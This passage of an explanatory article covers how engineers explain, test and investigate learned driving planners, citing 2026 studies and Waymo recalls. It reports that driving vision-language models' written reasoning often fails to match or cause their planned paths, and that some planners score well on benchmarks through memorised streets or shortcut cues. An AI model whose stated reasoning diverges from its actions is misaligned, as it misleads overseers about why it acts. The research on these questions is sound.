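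Yang and colleagues also tested whether they could predict bad plans from the maps. They reduced each map to three numbers that measure how concentrated the important patches are across all the images, within each image and among the cameras. They reasoned that a plan is fragile if it depends on one small area or one camera. For three planners (BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD), they used these numbers to fit simple regressions on 80% of the nuScenes validation scenes and tested them on the rest.

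Given one plan that would hit something and one that would not, the regression gave the colliding plan the higher risk score 76 to 78% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a regression based on the number and layout of objects was right 55 to 61% of the time. The maps were less useful for predicting how far a plan would be from the human path, with a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.34. When the researchers flagged the 10% of plans with the highest risk scores, they caught about 40% of the worst tenth, so about six in ten flagged plans were not among the worst.

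These tests were open-loop, and each map took between 3 and 21 minutes to compute, depending on the planner. That is fast enough for an investigation but too slow for use in a moving car. Which of the three numbers was most informative also differed between planners, so engineers would probably have to refit the warning for each new planner.

### Reading the features

Engineers can test what a network represents with a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from the network's features while the network itself stays unchanged. A linear probe for pedestrians calculates

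p(pedestrian) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of features, w and b are numbers fitted to labelled frames, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe is accurate on new frames, the features contain information about pedestrians, or about something that appears alongside them, such as crossings.

A probe may detect information in the network that the planner does not use. Take a network with two features, where h₁ is 1 if a pedestrian is ahead and 0 otherwise, and h₂ is the car's speed in metres per second. If the planned speed is h₂, a probe can detect every pedestrian from h₁, but the car will not slow down for them. To find out whether the planner uses h₁, engineers have to change h₁ and run the rest of the network. Here, changing h₁ from 1 to 0 has no effect. If the planned speed were h₂ − 8h₁, the same change would raise the planned speed by 8 metres per second.

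In a real network, information about pedestrians may be spread over thousands of features, and editing them can create a combination that no actual scene would produce. *CADET* made such edits by deleting objects, whereas the clustering in HEAT only showed what the features contained.

Attention weights are also easy to read and overinterpret. They set how much each earlier piece of text or image contributes when a model produces the next piece of its output. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models on about 50,000 nuPlan scenes to write out their reasoning and then a path. While one version produced the path, 27% of its final layer's attention went to text about the car's motion and route, 19% to the reasoning and 1.8% to the images.

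The reasoning received nearly a fifth of the attention, but it may have had little effect on planning. When the researchers replaced the decision in the reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the planning score barely changed, from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100. However, they measured attention in a version trained with reinforcement learning and replaced the decision in a version without it, so the two results don't describe exactly the same network. The path could also have changed without much effect on the score.

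### Reasons in words

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write a sentence before planning a path, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". A separate component then generates the path from features of both the images and the sentence. The path can therefore depend on the sentence, the images or both. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, points out that producing a path after some reasoning doesn't mean the reasoning caused it.

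Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the text while keeping the images the same. Any change in wording can disturb a network, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. Blanking the cameras moved the path by an average of 2.6 to 3.3 metres, and the table gives the movement left after the subtraction as a share of that distance.

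| Edit to the reasoning | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 26% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Replaced with meaningless filler | 17% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision taken from another scene | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| Decision negated | 1% | 3% | 18% |
| Decision rewritten to be wrong | 10% | 15% | 19% |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning, so a wrong sentence can change its path. But it plans much the same path without a sentence, since deleting the sentence moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. The percentages are hard to judge because they are relative to the effect of blanking the cameras, which is a drastic change. Nudging left instead of right should move a path by perhaps a metre, so even a model that followed its text perfectly might score well below 100%.

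Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited sentences matched the paths. When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. The way they measured direction may partly explain this, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was heading. AutoVLA's text and path matched in 66 of 74 scenes from the same dataset, but it also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both.

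*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, let the models drive in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, the researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with text about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the model had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with its own reasoning. They also placed an obstacle in the road and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. The model always stopped when it used its own reasoning. With the false statement, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The statement had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car. If a model's reasoning influences its driving, a mistake in that reasoning can therefore cause a crash.

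The same study tested ORION, a model whose stated intentions matched its actions more closely than Alpamayo's did. One piece of ORION's own reasoning shortened its planned path in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it in 81.4% of steps, by an average of 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. The text therefore affected the path, but not through its meaning. ORION's stated intentions and actions probably matched closely because the model produced both the text and the path from the same images.

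CARLA's simulated images differed from the real-road data used to train Alpamayo. This probably made the model depend more on text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of its response as an upper bound. The response was three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1, an earlier version. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA used to match version 1.5's actions to its reasoning, although version 1.5 also had a stronger vision-language model and more training data.

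*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a conflicting result. The researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with text that called for different behaviour, and the model's path did not change, even when they hid some of the other inputs. But they tested only one scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues used 349, so the result shows at most that the text sometimes has no effect. The lack of correlation on this benchmark between causal answers and planning accuracy, mentioned earlier, is also uncertain. The correlation was −0.1 across 13 models, and with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

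The training data may explain why a model's reasoning can disagree with the path it plans. Song and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the path the driver went on to take, then had it write the reasoning for each training example. The text therefore justified a known outcome, and the model could learn to write such justifications separately from learning to plan. A model they trained without reasoning or images scored 92.92, slightly above the full model's 92.56. A model with reasoning and images but no text about the car's motion and route scored only 54.56. When they swapped left and right in the car's recorded history, the reinforcement-trained version planned to go in the wrong direction in every sample they checked, while its written reasoning still had the right direction.

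A model's written reasoning can respond to the images even when its path doesn't follow that reasoning. After Manalu and colleagues removed an object that a model had mentioned, the new reasoning never treated the object as still there, but the path sometimes didn't carry out the manoeuvre that the new reasoning described. Irrelevant objects can also affect the decisions that models give in words. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, hiding an irrelevant object changed these decisions about as often as hiding a relevant one, whereas people changed theirs only when a relevant object was hidden.

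Long reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving, so developers may train a faster model to reproduce its results. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that the faster model may keep the improvement in driving but lose the link between reasoning and action. Engineers would have to repeat these tests on the model that runs in the car.

### Which rule pressed on the path

A planner can also report on a fixed list of driving rules. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses six, which cover collisions, lanes, speed limits, physical feasibility, comfort and progress. Each rule has a penalty J that grows the more the planned path breaks the rule. The pressure from a rule is the size of the gradient of J with respect to the path, or how quickly the penalty changes with small changes to the path.

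The pressure is high when a planned path breaks a rule and low when it already complies. For example, if the speed penalty is the square of the excess over the limit in metres per second, its gradient is 4 at 2 metres per second over the limit, 2 at 1 metre per second over, and zero below the limit. Similarly, if a car brakes in good time for a pedestrian, its planned path is safe, so the collision pressure may be close to zero even though the pedestrian was the reason for braking.

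Calculating the gradients while driving would raise planning time from 251 to 465 milliseconds per step. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network to estimate the pressures from the planner's features, the scene and the path. This network added no measurable delay. In closed-loop simulation, its estimate of which rule exerted the most pressure matched the gradients in 71 to 72% of cases.

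They then compared the reported pressures with what happened over the next two to eight seconds. Averaged over the rules, the rank correlation between pressure and later risk was only 0.18 to 0.21. With the exact gradients it was only slightly higher, at 0.20 to 0.24, so the correlation is weak mostly because of the pressures themselves, not errors in estimating them. In the largest set of test scenes, the correlation was 0.30 for speeding and 0.16 for collisions, which depend more on other road users.

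The additional network works much like a probe, since removing it would leave the path unchanged. The rules did influence the planner through fine-tuning, because the researchers used the same penalties to train it. On difficult scenes, fine-tuning raised the planner's collision-avoidance score from 87.0 to 92.1 and lowered its progress score from 92.7 to 90.1. But these changes don't show that the rule with the highest reported pressure determined a particular path. The researchers did not test this by intervening on the rules, and they leave such tests to future work.

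### Boxes, lanes and signals

Modular end-to-end systems still output detected objects, lanes and traffic signals. If a car hits a cyclist and the log contains no box for the cyclist, perception is an obvious place to look for the fault. These outputs are much quicker to obtain than heat maps because the system produces them anyway.

The boxes a network draws around detected objects may not explain its driving decisions, because the planner may bypass them. In many designs, one branch of the network draws the boxes while the planner works from the features that feed that branch. The planner can then brake for a cyclist who has no box, or ignore one whose box is accurate. A missing box is therefore weak evidence that the planner lacked information about the cyclist, since the features may still have contained it.

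If developers give the planner only a list of detected objects, lanes and signals, it can't respond to a cyclist who isn't on the list. But it also loses whatever else the list leaves out, such as a police officer's hand signals or where a pedestrian is looking. Even a planner restricted to the list can ignore an object on it and rely on the car's own speed instead. With or without this restriction, engineers have to delete or move an object and run the planner again to learn whether that object affected the path.

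Despite these limits, readable outputs are probably the most practical starting point for tracing a behaviour to its training data, because engineers can calculate the influence of the numbers in them. In the earlier example of the unlabelled cyclists, the detector's low confidence in distant cyclists would be one such number in the log.

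## Why tests before release miss some behaviour

Engineers can trace or explain a behaviour only after someone has noticed it. Tests before release should reveal most problems, but they cover a limited set of situations. A policy can also pass them for reasons that don't hold elsewhere, for example because it has memorised the test streets or relies on a cue that happens to work in every test scene.

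### Memorised streets

NAVSIM keeps its test drives out of the training data, but its recording cars drove the same streets many times. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They therefore redivided the recordings so that each district of Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore fell entirely within the training, validation or test set, which cut the overlap to 0.2%.

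They trained each planner once on the original split and once on the geographic one, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The version from the original split could have trained on other drives through the same places. The last two columns show how much lower the geographic version scored at places where one of those drives had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and at all other places.

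| Planner | Original split | Geographic split | Fall where a training drive had passed | Fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP has no cameras and can't recognise a place, so its fall of 1.5 points suggests that the different mix of training scenes explains only a small part of the larger falls. The other planners lost almost nothing at places that the original training drives had not passed. LTF improved there, because of about ten Singapore drives by one vehicle. The original split had therefore made the planners better only at particular places. Most of the loss came from scenes in which a planner scored zero. For DiffusionDrive, the share of these scenes rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its average in the remaining scenes fell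 by only 1.4 points.

In one Boston scene, the car has to cross a wide junction without lane markings. All the training drives in the original split cross it by the same path, and DiffusionDrive and LTF both followed that path when trained on them. When trained on the geographic split, LTF turned right and left the road, and DiffusionDrive drifted to the left. On a Las Vegas road, the training drives follow a slight bend that neither the lane centre lines nor the camera images show. The models trained on the original split followed the bend, while those trained on the geographic split continued straight and hit a vehicle. At a large Las Vegas junction with many possible lanes, the models trained on the original split mapped only the turning lane that earlier drives had used.

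These two planners also predict a map of their surroundings, and about 65% of the map's area is outside the cameras' view or hidden behind objects. DiffusionDrive trained on the original split predicted the road there almost as accurately as in the visible area, but the version trained on the geographic split did clearly worse in the hidden area. Removing the map task from training didn't close the gap in driving scores, so the planners had memorised places even though no training objective required it.

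Memorising roads can help a robotaxi that works in one district, as a detailed map can. But engineers can't easily find a route stored in a network's parameters or correct it after roadworks, as they could with a map.

In an earlier study, *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) reached a different conclusion about memorisation. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score there rose from 39.0 to 42.7 on a later version of NAVSIM. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of DiffusionDrive and LTF, both lost about 11 points there. The DrivoR test included artificially rendered views away from the recorded path, while Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes. The planners also differed, so it remains unclear whether memorisation raises scores on rendered scenes too.

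Löwens and colleagues found another weakness in the NAVSIM benchmark. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored image features from earlier drives near the same spot, which contain the road layout but not the current traffic. DrivoR scored 91.1 with the stored features, 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. The car's initial speed and acceleration often showed that the human driver was already braking, and the planner only had to continue braking for four seconds. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, the same method scored 34.7, compared with 61.0 with cameras. A high NAVSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a planner reacts to other road users.

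### One test score, many policies

Even a test in entirely new places may not distinguish between two policies that behave differently in rare situations. Suppose that at every junction in a training pool, the signal pole stands 2 metres beyond the stop line. A policy measures the distance to the line, l, and to the pole, q, and stops after

w · l + (1 − w) · (q − 2)

metres, where w is a learned number. Since q − 2 always equals l in the pool, the policy stops exactly at the line whatever the value of w. Changing w doesn't change the error, so training leaves it at its random starting value.

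Suppose one training run starts with w = 0.9 and another with w = 0.1. Both policies score perfectly on any test that uses ordinary junctions. Then they reach a junction where the city has moved the stop line back to give trams room to turn. The line is 20 metres away and the pole is 30. The first policy stops after 20.8 metres. The second stops after 27.2 metres, more than 7 metres past the line and possibly in the path of a tram.

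D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test. This is a problem when those models behave differently outside that test. When training is underspecified, the random seed can determine which cue a model uses, whereas every run would learn to rely on a misleading cue if it improved the fit to the data.

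Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images was almost no help in predicting how well it would do on the pixelated ones. In another experiment, ten models for examining photographs of the retina performed similarly on the camera types used in training but differed from one another on a new one. Driving networks might diverge in the same way after a carmaker changes its cameras.

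The closest recent evidence from driving is the Pittsburgh test, in which Poh and colleagues trained three copies of LTF with Pittsburgh data and three without it, using different seeds. The loss in Pittsburgh ranged from 5.4 to 14.8 points, depending on which two copies they compared. Codevilla and colleagues had also found that two policies trained on the same ten hours of data could fail in different ways.

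Planners with different designs can diverge even more. Gao and colleagues list similar scores for AutoVLA (89.2) and garage (88.6) on the later version of NAVSIM, but AutoVLA passed 12.9% of the turns in the Odyssey simulator and garage passed 40.6%. The two planners also differ in their networks and training, so this isn't strictly underspecification, but it shows that planners with similar scores can perform very differently on a particular manoeuvre.

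Engineers could train several copies and look for scenes where their plans disagree. Pairs of classifiers in the 2020 study disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary images and on 50.9% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. But copies that all rely on the same wrong cue will agree. Choosing the copy that does best on one difficult test isn't reliable either. Le and Cao (2026) warn in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, a study of networks in general, that a lucky seed may lose its advantage on a different test set.

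### How many miles are enough

Driving on real roads avoids some of these problems, but serious failures are so rare that measuring their rate takes a huge number of miles. If an event happens at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of driving N miles without one is e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so after N event-free miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N.

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death. The US rate was 1.10 in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the national road-safety regulator. Showing a rate below 1.10 would take about 273 million miles without a death. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that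 distance. If one death occurred on the way, the required distance would rise to about 430 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock introduced this argument to the debate about automated cars in *Driving to safety* (2016). Showing that automated cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer than showing that they are no worse. If their true death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive roughly five to six billion miles to have an even chance of showing any improvement with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

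Waymo's fleet had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles by 2026, so a fleet can now cover distances of this size after release. They are still far too long to drive before each update. The bound also applies only to similar driving, so event-free miles in Phoenix provide little evidence about driving in snow in Boston.

Frequent problems are easier to measure than rare ones. A test of 30,000 miles without a needless emergency stop is enough to show that such stops happen less than once every 10,000 miles. But if one kind of junction causes them and the test route doesn't include it, the average won't reflect the problem.

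### Starting again after an update

The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, and retraining can change it. Suppose the old version drove 250 million miles without a death and the new one has driven 10 million. From its own miles alone, the new version's rate could be as high as 30 per 100 million. If its engineers could show that its rate is at most k times the old one, the bound would be

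3 / (N₁/k + N₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the miles driven by the old and new versions. With k = 1, the bound is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. With k = 5, each old mile counts as a fifth of a mile, and the bound rises to 5.

Any value of k is hard to justify for rare failures, because retraining can change a manoeuvre that the new clips don't show. In *LaWanle*, for example, recovery training changed ordinary turns. *ContinualDrive* (2026) is a benchmark for testing systems that are retrained repeatedly.

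An average score can hide these regressions. If an update fixes 300 scenes in a suite of 10,000 and breaks 200 others, the pass rate rises by one percentage point. Engineers can find the 200 by comparing the two versions scene by scene, but this comparison can miss a regression if the suite has too few scenes of the affected situation. A version that fails 5% of its encounters with school buses still has a 36% chance of passing all 20 school-bus scenes in a test.

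Confidence in an update therefore depends partly on what engineers knew before the car drove its first mile. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, describes later work that combines this knowledge with mileage and tries to account for changes in the car or its use. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a version has a death rate of 5 per 100 million miles, and a 90% chance that its rate is 0.5. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance of the higher rate falls to about 1%. If they had started at 50%, it would still be almost 10%. Even with this approach, according to the post, strong claims remain hard to prove.

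### What a simulator leaves out

Simulation lets engineers run both versions through the same emergency thousands of times without endangering anyone. They can add a pedestrian, delay a braking car or change the weather. These tests often reveal failures that recorded scenes miss. In the RealEngine simulator, the version of DrivoR that relied on stored features scored 87.1 in open-loop tests and 72.3 when it controlled the car. Its score was 28.1 when Löwens and colleagues used scenes with added road users.

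Open-loop scores can still predict which planners will do better overall. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight planners and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The correlation was only 0.45 for NAVSIM's collision measure. SafeDrive, which avoided collisions best, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises slow driving more heavily. A developer could use NAVSIM to discard weak planners early, but not to learn how a particular planner will fail.

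A simulator can measure failures only in situations its developers included. Suppose these situations make up 99.99% of the miles driven on real roads, and the simulator correctly estimates 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles for them. If the system kills someone once every 10,000 miles in the remaining 0.01%, that adds one death per 100 million miles of overall driving. The true rate is then about 1.5, or about three times the simulated rate. Simulating more miles of the same situations would make the 0.5 estimate more precise but would not reveal the additional deaths.

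The behaviour of simulated road users is also limited. In the later version of NAVSIM, other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Such a driver never waves another car through or brakes out of anger. Developers can train more varied simulated traffic on recordings, but if those recordings come from the planner's training pool, any reaction missing from the pool will also be missing from the test.

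Results also depend on the simulator and its controller. Five of the models Gao and colleagues tested had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. These models passed an average of 64% of the turns there and 36% on the other two simulators. When the researchers replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, their policy passed half as many turns. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore recommends checking any claim against both real recordings and a simulator with reactive traffic.

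A simulator's scoring rules can also mislead engineers. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Bench2Drive took its limits on acceleration and similar quantities from an earlier benchmark, and previous work had not checked whether they still measured comfort in closed-loop tests. A version of DrivoR without cameras or stored features scored 86.9 for comfort on Bench2Drive, the highest in the comparison by Löwens and colleagues, but successfully completed only 2.4% of the routes.

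### What safety standards require

Safety standards address these gaps by regulating how developers build a system and justify its safety, instead of setting one final test. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector that works as designed but misses a cyclist. It divides situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones, for instance through long road tests and varied simulations. They must also show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and they must keep monitoring the system after release.

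ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to machine learning and covers data in much more detail. Developers have to derive dataset requirements from the system's safety goals, then check properties such as completeness, representativeness and the independence of training and test data. A test set that overlaps geographically with the training data, as NAVSIM's does, would be hard to defend as independent if the developer wanted to show that a car could drive in new places.

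UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer to produce a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The developer must explain how it collected and labelled the training data and how well the data match the intended use. It must also address unknown hazards, partly by defining measurements that would show after release that an assumption was wrong. When it changes the system, it must reconsider the affected parts of the argument.

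None of the three specifies how many school buses a pool should contain or how many miles a new version must drive. A developer who follows them may notice that school buses are missing from the data, but only if someone thinks of school buses or the search for unknown hazards finds one.

### A second check on the plan

A developer can also try to limit the harm from failures that testing missed by passing each learned plan through a separate program with fixed rules, which blocks any plan that would, for example, hit a detected object or leave the road. Waymo and NVIDIA both run additional safety software alongside their learned planners. Checking a plan against a few rules is much simpler than choosing one, so engineers can test the checker more thoroughly. If its rules don't change when the planner is retrained, much of the evidence about the checker remains valid.

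Some simulation results support using fixed rules in emergencies. Gao and colleagues cite a benchmark with 28 kinds of safety-critical event, in which a rule-based planner succeeded in 81% of cases and the best of 20 learned policies in 62%. But rule-based planners in simulators often receive information that a real car would have to get from its sensors. Even with such information, a rule-based planner scored 89.1 in the NAVSIM comparison by Löwens and colleagues, lower than DrivoR, which used cameras.

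Rules also prevent only the mistakes they cover. When Gao and colleagues removed the layer of speed rules from their policy, its overall score on AlpaSim fell by 0.12 on a scale of 0 to 1. The policy still passed about as many turns as before, because the layer did not correct steering.

The main objection to the checker is that it may depend on the same perception as the planner. Suppose a planner produces a dangerous plan once every 10,000 hours and the checker misses 1% of such plans. If the cause of a dangerous plan doesn't affect the chance that the checker misses it, one gets through every million hours. But if 30% of the dangerous plans occur because perception missed an object, and the checker works from the same list of objects, it misses all of those and 1% of the rest, or 30.7% in total. One then gets through about every 33,000 hours. A separate radar or lidar system would reduce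 this dependence, though fog or heavy rain could still affect several sensors at once.

A checker can also cause unexpected behaviour. If it examines ten plans a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, it will interrupt the car about once every 28 hours of driving. Stopping can be dangerous on a motorway or halfway across a junction. A rule against crossing the centre line could leave the car stuck behind a parked van. An intervention could also put the planner in a situation that its training pool doesn't contain. The speed rules in *Lao Siji*, for example, may have contributed to front collisions.

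Engineers can look for these conflicts before release by running the checker without letting it control the car and recording each plan it would have rejected. Some of those plans will be dangerous, but others will be safe plans that the checker wrongly flagged. If the planner and checker both miss the same cyclist, the checker won't flag the plan, so the test won't record the error.

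## What investigations of real incidents have established

Some failures that tests miss appear once the cars are on public roads. In the United States, these failures also lead to public documents, which differ in how much they prove. When NHTSA opens an investigation, it records what people have reported and what it wants to find out. When a company recalls its software, NHTSA publishes a report written by the company, so any explanation in it is the company's own. NHTSA's acknowledgement of a recall adds little. For example, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) restates Waymo's account of a problem and makes no finding about it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, does determine a probable cause, but its investigations often take more than a year.

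### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus and drove past its left side while students were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

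NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Austin's school district had documented 19 such incidents since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school.

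Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, which for Waymo include public buses and school buses. The feature predated the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the system sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo did not claim that the cars had failed to detect the buses.

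Getting out of a bus's way is usually good driving, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate overall. Engineers who tested the manoeuvre or the prediction method alone could have missed the problem. Waymo knows of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.5 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 25 days to cover that distance.

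The report does not explain what "changes to the method" means. Waymo may have retrained a network on new recordings, replaced the network, or changed how other software used its output. If the training data contained many public buses pulling away from stops and few school buses waiting for children, a network might have learned that a stopped bus is about to leave. This would fit the behaviour, but no public evidence favours it over the other explanations.

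Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over clearing the way. This changes what a car does when its software classifies it as blocking a bus, but does not necessarily correct a wrong classification. The same update included other changes to behaviour around school buses, so later results can't show which change helped.

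Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025). But the Austin district reported at least five more violations after the fix (BGR, *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, 2025).

### The wrong answer from Michigan

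At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the opposite side of an undivided road. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Meanwhile, other vehicles drove past the bus in both directions. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

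In the January drive, the car had sent a request for help and received a wrong answer from a person. To a bystander, this would have looked much like the earlier incidents, in which a car stopped for a bus and then drove past it. If an engineer grouped both kinds of incident and searched for the training clips behind them, the January drive would add noise to the search, because its immediate trigger was the person's reply.

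The assistant's mistaken reply of "No" doesn't establish the cause either. The car needed help to recognise a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms in clear daylight, and Waymo's design allowed that one reply to set the car moving. The NTSB's account does not explain why the assistant answered "No", and the agency had not yet determined a probable cause when it published the account.

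Remote assistance could also affect later training. Waymo's system learns increasingly from its own past driving, so a drive like this one could enter the training data as an example of acceptable behaviour if neither the Critic nor an engineer flagged it. There is no evidence that this happened.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. The agency opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA also wants to identify what caused the later incidents. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus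 safety violations*.

These statements can both be true, and neither gives the rate of violations. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo completed the fix, and about 36 school weeks passed between the fix and the query. NHTSA has not made the total number of incidents public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. But if, hypothetically, there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.8.

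A lack of citations is also weak evidence that the violations stopped. A citation requires a police officer or a camera to record the violation, and schools close for much of the summer. Waymo found the first known case of the September fault through its own monitoring, and that case never led to a citation.

A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car passed illegally, before and after the fix. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which would supply the denominator. Even a large fall in the rate would not answer the recall query's second question, because the remaining violations could come from the original fault, remote assistants or something else.

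### Flooded roads and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but kept going. By Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the fault was therefore in how the car responded to the water. The same day, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. It recalled 3,791 vehicles while still developing a final remedy, which NHTSA told it to describe in an amended report.

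In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restrictions evidently did not keep all the cars out of the water. Such restrictions depend on predicting where floods will occur, while a car that reliably stopped for deep water would be safer even where the forecast was wrong.

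Waymo's recall over police hand signals followed a collision on 8 May. The most detailed account is AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car site's summary of the filing. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the officer was temporarily out of view and reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November.

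The car had recognised and obeyed the officer's signal, but only while the officer was in view. A human driver would remember the instruction. Engineers could make the system store the instruction until an officer cancels it, or train the network on clips in which an officer disappears from view and the driver keeps waiting. It is not clear from the public accounts which approach Waymo took.

### Closed freeway lanes, twice

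Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had put extra measures in place. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

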